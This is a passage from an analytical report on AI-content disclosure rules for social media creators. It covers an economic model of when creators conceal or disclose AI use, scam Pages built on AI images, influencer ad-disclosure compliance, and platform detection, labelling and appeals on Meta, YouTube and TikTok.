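| Value kept after an AI label (f) | By hand | AI, concealed | AI, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **0.20** | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | **0.23** | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.33 | **0.38** |

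Creators do better concealing AI use than working by hand once f exceeds 0.506, and better disclosing it than concealing it once f exceeds 0.769. About 51% of creators therefore work by hand, 26% conceal their AI use and 23% disclose it. Of those who use AI, 47% disclose. That share is close to what audits have found on TikTok, but only by coincidence, since nobody estimated these values from real creators.

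In the model, the creators who conceal their AI use are those whose audiences moderately dislike AI. Creators whose audiences dislike it most don't use it, because they earn more from handmade work. This part of the model doesn't apply to creators who profit only if viewers believe them, such as someone posting fake flood footage, because they have no handmade alternative.

A penalty of p lowers the payoff from concealment by 0.42p. At f = 0.643, handwork and disclosure both have a payoff of 0.2, while concealment has a payoff of 0.246 without a penalty. Concealment therefore stops being worthwhile for anyone when 0.42p reaches 0.046, or p ≈ 0.11. Creators below f = 0.643 then work by hand, and those above it use AI and disclose it.

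That small penalty, about a tenth of the value of a handmade post, raises the disclosure rate from 47% to 100%. But only about half of the creators who had been concealing their AI use start to disclose it. The rest go back to working by hand. A disclosure rate can therefore rise partly because fewer people are using AI.

### What the platform gains and creators lose

Wu and colleagues compare this disclosure rule with a policy under which the platform labels any AI content it detects but asks creators for nothing. Creators whom the detector catches then lose value because of the AI label, but they don't face a penalty or the extra loss of trust. The example gives these results:

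| | No disclosure rule | Rule without a penalty | Rule with p ≈ 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators who work by hand | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| Creators who use AI | 60% | 49% | 36% |
| Unlabelled AI-made posts, as a share of all posts | 24% | 11% | 0% |
| Creators' average payoff | 0.274 | 0.251 | 0.245 |
| Platform's average revenue per post | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.281 |

With a penalty, the rule raises the platform's revenue by about 5% and lowers creators' average payoff by about 11%. The platform gains because it takes a share of what posts earn and pays none of the cost of making them. A creator who switches from AI to handmade work that earns slightly more but costs her twice as much raises the platform's revenue at her own expense. Without a penalty, the platform gains almost nothing from the rule.

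Wu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the rule always leaves creators as a group worse off. In the example, no creator gains. Those who would have worked by hand anyway earn the same as before, and almost everyone else earns less.

With the other values unchanged, the rule raises the platform's revenue only when v is between about 0.64 and 1.36. Below that range, nobody uses AI, so the rule has no effect. Above it, AI posts are so good that the platform loses more from marking them down than it gains from extra handwork.

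Whether the rule helps the platform also depends on how much AI saves creators. If AI posts are somewhat better than handmade ones (v = 1.2), the rule helps only when using AI costs between about 9% and 72% as much as working by hand. When AI saves little, creators already tend to use it only where it earns more, so the platform has little to correct. When AI costs almost nothing, so many creators would use it despite the rule that the revenue lost to labels outweighs the gain. On this model, platforms' interest in disclosure rules could fade as AI gets better and cheaper.

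Wu and colleagues describe the platform's best enforcement policy as moving from strict deterrence to partial screening and finally to deregulation as AI improves. In the example, though, the best penalty first rises, from about 0.11 when v is 1 to 0.31 when v is 1.3, because better AI makes concealment more tempting. It then stays at 0.31 while the temptation keeps growing, so some creators start to conceal. The best penalty drops to zero when v reaches about 1.9.

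The platform may have little reason to improve its detector. In the model, once AI is good enough for some creators to conceal their use of it, better detection lowers the platform's revenue, because viewers value a post less when its creator is caught. A real platform also has to consider regulators and advertisers, which the model leaves out.

### How far the assumptions hold

Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is equally accurate for AI and human work, so at an accuracy (β) of 0.6 it would wrongly flag 40% of handmade posts. They also assume that wrongly flagged creators can appeal for free and always win. As long as appeals work that well, the errors don't hurt creators and the assumption of equal accuracy is harmless.

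The errors matter a great deal if appeals can fail. Suppose half of appeals fail, and viewers then treat a handmade post like one whose creator concealed AI use. For a creator with f = 0.5, the payoff from working by hand falls from 0.20 to 0.12, while the payoff from concealing AI use, if there is no penalty, remains 0.20. An honest creator who had narrowly preferred handwork would now do much better to use AI and hide it, since the platform may accuse her either way.

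Detection also depends on how a creator used AI. The detector in the prototype feed missed edited images far more often than fully generated ones. Suppose a platform's detector catches 70% of generated images but only 35% of edited ones. With k at 0.8 and no penalty, the cutoffs are 0.68 for generated images and 0.90 for edited ones. A creator who edited a photograph would then have less reason to disclose than one who generated an image, even if their audiences minded AI equally. This may be part of why auditors found labels on far fewer of the TikTok posts that mixed AI with other material.

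Wu and colleagues also leave viewers' suspicion of unlabelled posts out of the model. That suspicion drives unraveling, so unraveling can't happen in the model. An AI post that the detector misses keeps its full value no matter how many other creators conceal AI use. In the example without a penalty, viewers treat all unlabelled posts as human work, even though about 17% are AI-made.

Suspicion wouldn't necessarily help honest creators, though. If viewers took 5% off the value of every unlabelled post, the cutoff for disclosure would fall from 0.769 to 0.731, so more AI users would disclose. But the payoff from working by hand would also fall, from 0.20 to 0.165, so fewer people would choose it. Creators who work without AI would lose out because others conceal their use of it, unless they could prove how they worked, and needing proof brings back the problem with badges.

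Creators in the model don't compete for attention either. On a real feed, a viewer who skips a labelled clip may watch a handmade one instead. Some creators could then gain from other people's disclosures, so the finding that creators lose as a group is less certain.

Each creator also posts only once, which makes exposure look less damaging than it would be for the weather creator, whose real footage would come under suspicion too. A much lower k can roughly represent this added harm. With k at 0.2 instead of 0.8, creators in the example never gain by concealing, even without a penalty. Creators who post from anonymous accounts they can abandon have no such reputation to lose.

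The model treats f as fixed, but viewers may mind AI less as it becomes ordinary, or more if they come to associate labels with careless work. The model also assumes that f is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so an AI label halves a post's value on average. Carney and colleagues found a much smaller loss on TikTok, about 7 or 8% of likes. If likes are a fair measure of value, a typical f would be around 0.92. With k at 0.8 and no penalty, a creator with that f should disclose if the platform catches about 30% or more of concealed AI posts.

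In 2025, TikTok caught far fewer than that. In the audit of accounts that mass-produced AI content, it had labelled only about 2% of the posts whose creators hadn't disclosed AI use. At that rate, only creators with an f above 0.99 would be better off disclosing, yet these accounts had disclosed AI use in 42% of their posts. Some may have overestimated the risk of being caught or feared heavier sanctions, and others may have had audiences who didn't mind AI. Many probably disclosed because the rule required it or because they thought it was right, and none of the model's eight quantities captures those motives.

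## Whether the norm survives deceptive uploaders

Whether uploaders follow a disclosure norm depends partly on what they gain when viewers believe a post is real. Most creators who hide their AI use would lose only part of their audience by admitting it, but a fraudster who collects donations for the victims of an AI-generated flood would lose all the donations, because people give only if they believe the victims exist.

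### What uploaders gain from a false belief

| Uploader | Gain if viewers think the post is real | What an honest label takes away | Reasons to disclose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Usually very little | A few likes | The rule, habit, wanting fair credit |
| Professional creator | Some extra engagement | Part of that engagement and some trust | A reputation and a valuable account |
| Engagement farm | Clicks, followers, advertising revenue | Anything from nothing to nearly all of it | Keeping an account that earns money |
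| Scammer | Money or personal details | Nearly everything | Almost none |
| Political deceiver | Damage to an opponent, or support for a cause | Much of the effect, but not all | Very few |

Engagement farms, which post in bulk to attract attention, are the hardest uploaders to classify because only some of their pictures depend on viewers believing they are real. People will look at a picture of Jesus as a crab whether or not it is labeled as AI-generated. But when they comment on a picture of a child beside a cake she supposedly baked, they do so to encourage the child. The mass-production accounts on TikTok that disclosed about 42% of their posts presumably had plenty of content that would attract attention even with a label.

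A label may not prevent political deception either. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, many viewers still relied on a fake confession after being warned that it was a deepfake. Someone who wants to damage a politician could therefore label such a video and still do some harm. Deceivers thus have less to lose by disclosing, but their compliance would hardly be a success for the norm.

### Fake cakes and stolen Pages

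DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, examined 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Half the Pages had more than 81,000 followers. The researchers sorted the Pages into spam, scams and "other creators", who posted AI images in bulk without disclosing their use of AI but showed no clear signs of manipulation.

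Nothing indicated that AI had made most of the images, and many had captions that an AI label would have contradicted. A common one was "Made it with my own hands," under pictures of people with carvings or drawings. Commenters congratulated a child on a painting when both were AI-generated.

Spam Pages often put a link to a website full of advertisements in the first comment. Accounts on scam Pages sometimes replied to people who seemed to believe the picture was real, and asked for personal information or offered products that didn't exist. A scammer only needs to fool the few viewers who might pay.

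One unlabelled picture of a kitchen reached 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023. Its Page had previously been about cooking.

Most of these Pages broke no disclosure rule by not saying they used AI. Meta began labelling AI content only after the researchers had collected their data. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that even in August 2026, Meta's rule for Instagram creators covered realistic video and audio but not images. The researchers who studied the Pages were also looking for deceptive uses of AI, so their sample can't show how common such Pages were.

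### Cases since the rules arrived

Disclosure rules haven't stopped deceptive AI posts. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found that accounts specialising in automated AI content had posted over 80% of the AI imagery it identified in TikTok's search results in June 2025. These accounts post in bulk, hoping a few posts will go viral. The report also notes that people have used AI-generated content to sell questionable health supplements and to make murdered children appear to narrate their own deaths.

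In August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found fabricated war footage and deepfake segments hidden inside longer compilation videos. The deepfakes for which they had view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The largest collection of misleading posts comes from X. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) collects about 152,000 Community Notes on misleading pictures and videos, and the posts they corrected. One post showed an AI-generated picture of a building at a stated location, and the note's writer used satellite imagery to show that the building didn't match the place.

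By their classification, AI had generated the media in about 14% of cases. Yet fewer than 1% of all the posts mentioned AI. Even if every mention came from an AI-generated post, at most about 7% of those posts admitted it. (Rijsbosch and colleagues describe the study as finding AI mentions in about half of AI-generated image posts, but that figure seems to refer to the notes.)

The 7% suggests that disclosure in the text is rare among posts that other users considered misleading. It isn't a disclosure rate for X, because the researchers searched the text of posts and didn't count X's own AI label, and because creators who disclosed clearly were less likely to attract a correction.

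### When concealment pays

Suppose a label would remove the whole value of a deceptive post, V. Let q be the chance that the platform catches the uploader and P the penalty. An uploader who conceals AI use keeps V with probability 1 − q and pays P with probability q. Disclosing earns nothing, so concealment pays while

(1 − q)V > qP

Concealment is therefore unprofitable only if the penalty is at least V(1 − q)/q. The table shows this minimum for a fraudster who expects €1,000 in donations.

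| Chance of being caught (q) | Smallest penalty that deters | For a €1,000 fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67V | €670 |
| 33% | 2.0V | €2,000 |
| 2% | 49V | €49,000 |

The middle row matches the share of deepfakes on risky subjects that had a label in August 2026. Creators had probably applied some of those labels themselves, so the platform's chance of catching an uploader who didn't disclose may have been lower. The last row roughly matches TikTok's record with undisclosed posts from mass-production accounts in 2025.

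These penalties are too small if the platform acts late. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the median AI-generated video on X had been up for about 11 hours before anyone wrote a note on it, and X doesn't display a note until enough raters agree. If the fraudster has collected half the donations by the time he is caught, he keeps that money, so the penalty has to rise by half of V, to about 1.2V at a 60% chance of being caught and 2.5V at 33%.

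A big enough penalty will make an uploader of fake appeals stop posting rather than disclose, because a labelled appeal earns no more than not posting. For this group, a successful rule would reduce the number of fakes without increasing the number of labels.

### Accounts that cost nothing to lose

A platform can't take away more than the uploader has. The weather creator has spent years building an audience, so losing her account would be a serious penalty. The fraudster may have opened his account that morning. If he can replace it with €5 worth of time and effort, losing it is a penalty of about €5. A €1,000 fraud would then be unprofitable only if the platform caught 99.5% of attempts.

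Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem before generative AI. When people can easily get new identities online, they can misbehave without damaging their reputations. Cooperation can still emerge if newcomers accept worse treatment from people with established reputations. A platform could apply the same idea by showing a new account's posts to few people until it has a good record. Fraudsters would then need time to rebuild their reach after starting again, but honest newcomers would face the same delay.

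Stealing an old account avoids the wait. DiResta and Goldstein describe a Page called "Rock the Nation USA", which had promoted a touring band since 2011 and had about 9,400 followers. In December 2023 someone took it over, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI-generated images. It gained more than 300,000 followers within about a week, which the researchers considered suspicious. Fifty of the 125 Pages had changed their names, often from names about an unrelated subject.

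A thief who loses a stolen Facebook Page loses an audience that somebody else built. The original owner's reputation may even help the thief for a while. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, a March 2024 draft by DiResta and Goldstein, covered 120 Pages. One of them, "Love Baby", had years of reviews praising a shop in Maryland alongside newer ones warning that everything on the Page was AI-generated.

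### The posts that labels miss

If mostly honest creators disclose, a platform can have a respectable disclosure rate and still miss almost all the deception. Suppose a platform has 100 AI-generated posts, of which 80 are harmless and 20 are deceptive. If creators disclose 60% of the harmless posts and 5% of the deceptive ones, the overall disclosure rate is 49%, but 19 of the 20 deceptive posts go undisclosed.

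| | Harmless | Deceptive | Total | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-made posts | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Labelled | 48 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Unlabelled | 32 | 19 | 51 | 37% |

Labels cover 49% of the AI-made posts but only one of the 20 deceptive ones. If the platform then persuades harmless creators to label 90% of their AI-made posts, the overall rate rises to 73%. The other 19 deceptive posts remain unlabelled and now make up 70% of the unlabelled AI-made posts. A platform that reports only the overall rate could present this increase as great progress against deception.

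A viewer's chance of meeting a deceptive AI post is lower than the 37% and 70% figures, because a feed also contains human-made posts. With 900 of those, there are 951 unlabelled posts in the first case, of which 19, or 2%, are deceptive AI posts. Before anyone disclosed, the figure was 20 in 1,000, also 2%. An unlabelled post is therefore about as risky as it was before, but viewers may wrongly think it has become safer.

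### Disclosing just enough

An uploader can also disclose in a way that few viewers will notice or understand. Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts, 31 of which had a visible mark in the picture or video itself. In 14 of those 31, the only mark was a small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner, which means little to someone who doesn't know that Gemini is Google's AI. Most of the 31 also had a label or a mention in the caption, so small marks usually aren't meant to deceive. But a dishonest uploader could still use one to claim later that they had disclosed.

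An uploader could also use a compilation to deceive viewers. They could declare AI use for a video that opens with obvious animation, then let viewers take the invented battle scene that follows for real footage. The label would be accurate, but viewers couldn't tell from it which part to doubt.

Penalties for saying nothing can make disclosures that few viewers notice more attractive. On TikTok, for example, an uploader can bury a disclosure in a long list of hashtags. Suppose one viewer in ten notices it and the platform treats it as compliance. The uploader then keeps 90% of V unless the platform labels the clip itself. If the chance of that is 60%, the buried hashtag is worth 0.36V on average, while saying nothing is worth 0.4V − 0.6P, where P is the penalty. Once P exceeds about 7% of V, a deceptive uploader does better with the hashtag. A rule that punishes silence therefore needs to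 require a disclosure that viewers can see without opening anything.

### Calling real footage AI

People can also use the disclosure switch to discredit real footage. If the weather creator films a real flood that embarrasses the council, a supporter of the council could repost her video with the AI label turned on. Platforms check mainly for undeclared AI and penalize missing labels, so the supporter probably runs little risk. The platform may also be unable to disprove the label, since a file with no AI signal could still be AI-generated.

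Detection tools can lend such claims some support. Chrysidis and colleagues found that Community Notes writers increasingly link to answers from chatbots such as Grok as evidence that a picture is fake. They also tested six detectors and general AI models on images from 2023 to 2025. The tools wrongly labeled real images as AI-generated at rates ranging from 15% to 31%.

Someone who wants to dismiss a genuine photograph can keep trying detection tools until one labels it AI-generated. If the six tools' errors were independent, at least one would mislabel a genuine photograph 83% of the time. Tools tend to share some errors, so the true figure is probably lower, but it can't be below 31%, the error rate of the least reliable tool on genuine photographs. Newer tools may do better.

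Invented scenes might also make real ones less convincing. *Unspectacular Feed* suggests that dramatic AI images of wars and disasters lead people to expect suffering to look more dramatic, so genuine pictures seem unremarkable. Labeling these images as AI-generated may not prevent this, since viewers still see them.

### What happened with paid promotion

Paid promotion by influencers raises a similar problem. The creator knows whether a company paid for a post, the viewer doesn't, and the post may work better if the viewer never finds out. Influencers have been legally required to disclose paid promotion for years, and several bodies have measured compliance.

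In early 2024 the European Commission and consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland published a check of 576 influencers. Of these, 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it, according to *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, a notice from ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies. The share of advertisements with a disclosure could have been considerably higher, because the 20% excludes influencers who disclosed only some of theirs.

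For the UK Advertising Standards Authority's (ASA) *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025), reviewers identified 769 likely advertisements from a random sample of Instagram and TikTok accounts and judged that 57% had adequate disclosure. In the ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026), only 20% of 276 travel advertisements from November 2025 had adequate disclosure, and 69% had none. The travel posts were a curated sample, so the lower figure doesn't show that compliance fell between the two reports.

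The remaining 11% of travel advertisements used weaker disclosures, such as "gifted", "hosted" or an "ad" label visible only after expanding the caption. These resemble the buried AI hashtag.

Compliance seems to have been even worse on Twitter, now X. In *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler used more than 100 million posts to estimate that 96% of sponsored posts had no disclosure, or 82% by their most cautious estimate. They also found that undisclosed posts tended to come from smaller accounts, which may have less to lose or know the rules less well.

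These estimates depend heavily on how researchers identify undeclared advertisements, but in all of them a large share of advertising goes undisclosed, even though most influencers have accounts worth protecting and aren't trying to defraud anyone. Scammers are unlikely to be more careful about labelling AI content than influencers are about disclosing advertisements.

Enforcement seems to matter. In *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024) studied over a million posts by 400 influencers in four countries and trained a classifier to find undisclosed advertisements. Their counts imply that influencers disclosed 78% of sponsored posts in Germany, 15% in Brazil, 12% in the United States and 7% in the Netherlands. Germany and the Netherlands share EU rules on unfair commercial practices, but German courts had heard many cases about hidden advertising,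 while Dutch courts had heard none about influencers.

The German figure is probably somewhat too high. Some lower courts had suggested that influencers should mark all their posts as advertising, so some of the "disclosed" posts may not have been advertisements. The German classifier also tended to miss some sponsored posts. But these problems would have to be very large to explain the whole gap with the Netherlands.

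Other evidence on enforcement is mixed. The ASA followed up 122 accounts it had first monitored for a 2021 report and found that adequate disclosure had risen from 35% to 49%. It attributes part of the rise to its own monitoring and sanctions, though it had also changed its method. Ershov and colleagues found that disclosure on Twitter improved only slightly despite stronger enforcement.

AI disclosure may be harder to enforce than advertising disclosure. A sponsored post involves a company, usually an agreement, and often a discount code or trackable link. Regulators can pressure the company as well as the influencer. Someone who generates fake images of a flood at home needs no partner and may leave no record that an investigator can get.

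### Why keep a norm that deceivers ignore

A disclosure norm can be worth having even if no scammer follows it. In the example with 100 AI posts, the norm led people who meant no harm to label 48 posts. Without labels, some of those posts would have misled viewers. The weather creator's realistic flood clip could frighten someone with relatives in the town, and her label prevents that without any detection.

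The norm also reduces what platforms have to prove. To act against the flood appeal as a fraud, a platform has to show that the flood never happened or that the money isn't going to victims. Under a disclosure rule, it has to show only that the clip is realistic, that AI made it and that the uploader didn't say so. The ASA can similarly act against a hidden advertisement without showing that the product is bad. The lighter burden of proof matters most for supposed footage of a war zone, where nobody may be able to check what happened.

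A disclosure rule also applies to honest people who forget to tick a box, and they are much easier to punish than deceptive uploaders. They post under their own names, keep their accounts for years and probably don't remove the signals that AI tools leave in their files. A platform that enforces the rule mechanically could penalise many careless hobbyists and very few scammers. It could reduce the problem by warning people first and reserving severe penalties for repeated or harmful concealment.

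Honest disclosure can also reduce the amount of checking. Suppose a platform can recognise AI-made posts and wants to find the deceptive ones. With no disclosures, its reviewers must look at all 100 AI posts to find 20, or five for each deception. With the norm in the example, they can start with the 51 unlabelled ones and find 19, or about 2.7 for each. If harmless creators disclose 90% of the time, they need to check only about 1.4. (They can't ignore labelled posts completely, or deceivers could avoid review by disclosing something trivial.)

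This advantage depends on the platform being able to tell which unlabelled posts are AI-generated. If it can't, honest disclosure only reduces the number of posts it has to search from 1,000 to 951.

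## How detection and penalties change the choice

A disclosure rule puts pressure on a creator only if the platform detects some of her undeclared AI posts. In 2026, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook began to do more about the undeclared posts they detect.

### From upload to appeal

Suppose the weather creator uploads her flood clip and leaves the AI switch off. The platform first looks for provenance signals in the file. If it finds none, it may run a classifier, a program that estimates from the pixels or sound whether AI made the clip. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Instagram and TikTok say they look for provenance signals and for output from their own AI tools, YouTube adds an internal detection system it hasn't described in detail, and X names no method.

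If the platform concludes that AI made the clip, it can add a label, show the clip to fewer people, or both. It may then notify the creator, who can declare the AI use or dispute the finding.

Instagram also warns some creators before they post, and *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that Instagram's video-editing app, Edits, now does the same. A dishonest uploader can use the warning as a test. If he strips the metadata and the warning disappears, he knows that this check no longer detects anything.

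### YouTube's automatic labels

In May 2026, YouTube began labeling videos in which its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use, if the creators hadn't said whether they used AI. Creators who think the label is wrong can change the disclosure status in YouTube Studio, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). They can't remove the label if they made the video with YouTube's AI tools, such as Veo, or if C2PA metadata shows that the video is fully AI-generated.

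In those two cases YouTube has good evidence of where the video came from. In the others it relies on a classifier that could be wrong, and lets the creator overrule it. This protects people who filmed real footage, but it also lets a deceptive creator remove a correct label. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this arrangement might be a workable way to use imperfect detectors.

YouTube says that a label alone doesn't affect whether it recommends a video or lets it earn money. A creator who leaves the disclosure question blank therefore risks little more than having YouTube automatically add the label she should have applied herself. Automatic labels give creators hardly any new reason to disclose, though viewers may learn a good deal from them.

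They seem to have increased labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels were much more common on YouTube videos uploaded from July 2026 than on earlier ones. The new system may explain this, although more AI uploads or greater candour among creators would have the same effect.

### Reach limits on Instagram and Facebook

Instagram first made reach depend on disclosure for whole profiles. When it launched the optional "AI creator" label in May, it said the label wouldn't affect how it distributed content, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. On 31 August it renamed the label and began limiting the reach of profiles that feature an AI-generated person without declaring it.

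Instagram notifies these creators, who can check a page called Account Status to see whether they have lost recommendations (Gamble, *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*). They can regain recommendations by adding the label or winning an appeal. The August change didn't cover other AI content (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*), so it didn't affect the weather creator's flood clip.

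On 2 December, Meta extended the limits to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook, effective immediately. EconoTimes reports that when Meta detects a realistic AI post without the required label, it can stop suggesting it to people browsing Explore, Reels or their main feed on Instagram. The post may then reach only people who already follow the account. Meta lifts the restriction if the creator declares AI use or if a review finds that Meta made a mistake.

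Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI-generated content can lose recommendations for their whole profile or Page. Hutchinson reported this for Facebook, and Harrison Dupré and Sunnetci reported that it also applies to Instagram.

Lacsina writes in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that Meta doesn't remove posts just because AI made them, and that adding a label doesn't in itself reduce their reach. A label could still reduce reach indirectly, because viewers tend to like labelled posts less and recommendation systems generally favour posts that people like.

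The December rule requires the creator's own declaration even when Meta already has enough evidence to restrict the post. Meta is therefore trying to make creators responsible for what they declare, as well as to collect information.

Snapchat's policy gives creators the opposite incentive. Gamble reports that the platform no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its section for short public videos. Declaring such a video on Snapchat would therefore disqualify it from recommendation, while a creator who declares one on Instagram can keep her recommendations.

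### How often platforms catch undeclared posts

These penalties matter only when platforms detect AI-generated content. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

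Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* called the results "inconsistent and often underwhelming".

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test on 21 September. They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street, uploaded the 17 resulting files from an empty account, and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The table compares the September results with the March figures that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite.

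| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Instagram's improvement is probably real, because it appears even when the comparison is limited to the same companies' tools. In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to IPTC (2026), the organisation behind a widely used photo metadata standard, Instagram did poorly in March because it seemed to read IPTC's own metadata, which Meta's generator adds, but not the C2PA metadata that Google and OpenAI use. Instagram has apparently started to read more kinds of signal since then.

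Other platforms had different gaps. In March, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA metadata but not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the standard. In September, TikTok missed both OpenAI files but was the only platform to label the Kling AI video.

A creator's chance of being caught depends heavily on which tool she uses and where she posts. Someone who wants to avoid detection can test several tools by posting from a spare account, then use one whose output gets no label.

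Missing signals explain only some of the failures. The two files from the video company Luma had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Excluding those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. They missed the rest even though the original files contained evidence of AI.

The September test used files straight from the generator, so its results apply best to creators who are careless or don't try to hide anything. A fraudster who strips the signals first will be harder to catch. This may be one reason labels were less common on the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found already circulating.

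Reposting also makes detection harder, because platforms strip most of the signals that the next platform could use. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

### When the detector is wrong

Detectors also flag real footage. Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations, because platforms check far more posts that need no label than posts that do.

Suppose creators upload a million posts, of which 100,000 are realistic AI content that needs a label. The platform's detector catches 60% of the undeclared AI posts. The table shows what share of the detector's flags would be mistakes.

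| Posts needing no label that the detector wrongly flags | Mistaken share of flags if creators disclose half their AI posts | Mistaken share if they disclose 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 13% |
| 1% | 23% | 60% |
| 15% | 82% | 96% |

Suppose a platform has 100,000 AI posts that need a label and 900,000 posts that don't. Its detector catches 60% of undeclared AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the posts that need no label, or 9,000. If creators disclose half their AI posts, the detector catches 30,000 of the 50,000 undeclared ones, so 23% of its flags are mistakes. If they disclose 90%, it catches 6,000 of the 10,000 undeclared posts but still wrongly flags 9,000 others, so 60% of its flags are mistakes. As disclosure improves, a platform should therefore require stronger evidence before it penalises anyone.

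The bottom row uses the lowest error rate that Chrysidis and colleagues measured among the detection tools they tested. A platform could hardly penalise creators on the basis of a tool with that error rate. A provenance signal should be much safer evidence, but it can still mislead a platform about how much AI was involved. In 2024, for example, Meta's label appeared on photographs with only minor AI edits, as described in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

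Nobody outside Meta knows its current error rate. The company has acknowledged that "our systems may not always get this right", and Hutchinson expects stricter enforcement to produce more false positives. If only 1% of the labels on the 330 million Instagram items that Meta counted in October 2024 had been wrong, 3.3 million items would have been mislabeled.

Mistakes probably hurt new creators most, since they have few followers and depend on recommendations to find an audience. An established creator whose post reaches only her followers may still have thousands of viewers.

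They also hurt people whose footage is urgent. If the weather creator films a real flood and Instagram mistakes it for AI-generated content, a successful review three days later will do little to help people who needed the warning that afternoon.

### Whether appeals work

Under Meta's rule, a creator whose post is wrongly flagged as AI-generated can regain her reach by falsely declaring that AI made it, which is quicker than appealing.

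Suppose her flood video would get half its likes from recommendations during the two days a review takes. If she waits for the review, she loses those likes even if she wins. A false AI label might reduce her likes by about 7.5%, going by the loss that Carney and colleagues measured on TikTok, so she keeps more likes by accepting the label. Viewers then see real evidence of a flood labelled as AI, and a councillor who wants to dismiss the footage can cite the label.

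The best evidence on Instagram's appeals concerns a different kind of restriction. Carolina Are surveyed 100 pole-dancing creators about Account Status, the page where owners of AI-generated profiles can also check whether Instagram has stopped recommending their profiles. LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) reports that 72% said being able to appeal hadn't improved their experience. Some said Instagram repeatedly flagged posts they had already appealed, or never told them the result.

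This isn't a success rate for appeals, and Instagram has a history of wrongly restricting pole dancers' posts. AI cases may be easier to settle if the creator still has the original camera file. But the survey gives little reason to assume that appeals are quick and reliable, as Wu and colleagues do in their model. Many of the creators had also started censoring themselves to avoid punishment. Photographers could similarly respond to false AI flags by avoiding harmless editing tools that leave signals.

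Evidence from the camera could prevent some of these disputes. Lacsina reports that Instagram has introduced a "Captured with a camera" label for photos and videos whose origin it can verify, including ones the creator has cropped or brightened. Creators whose cameras don't record this evidence will still have to rely on review.

### Disclosing now or waiting

Meta's rule lets a creator who is caught not disclosing AI-generated content restore her reach by disclosing it. This is lenient towards people who forgot, but it also gives others a reason to say nothing and see whether Meta notices.

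Let d be the share of a post's likes that an AI label costs, q the chance that Meta detects the post, and L the share of likes lost while the post's reach is limited. A creator who discloses at once loses d. One who waits loses nothing if Meta misses the post. If Meta detects it, she loses L and then, once she has declared AI use, the label takes its share of what remains. Disclosing at once is better when

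q[L + d(1 − L)] > d

With d at 7.5%, the chance of detection has to exceed the following:

| Likes lost while reach is limited (L) | Chance of detection above which disclosing pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never |
| 10% | 45% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 14% |

If Meta restored a post's reach so quickly that the creator lost no likes, waiting would never be worse than disclosing. At the 82% detection rate Instagram achieved in September, however, disclosing is better if the limit reduces her likes by more than about 2%. At March's rate of 14%, the limit would have to reduce them by about half. Better detection has therefore probably done as much as the December penalty to make disclosure worthwhile on Instagram.

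This assumes that she doesn't know whether Meta will detect the post. In practice, she often learns this from the warning before posting. She then profits most by disclosing only when the warning appears, although Meta may still detect an undisclosed post later.

The rule on repeated violations makes waiting riskier for regular creators. If Meta restricted a profile after three detections, a creator who never disclosed would reach that point after about four posts at September's detection rate, or about 21 at March's. She would then lose recommendations for all her posts, including the ones she filmed. An uploader with a disposable account would lose much less.

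Waiting to disclose may also spare a creator the loss of trust that usually follows exposure. If she adds the label after Meta notifies her, later viewers may think she volunteered it. On YouTube she risks even less, because an automatic label doesn't affect recommendations and viewers can't tell who applied it. A creator who discloses early on YouTube probably does so because the rule requires it or because she thinks it is right.

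### Whether disclosure is still voluntary

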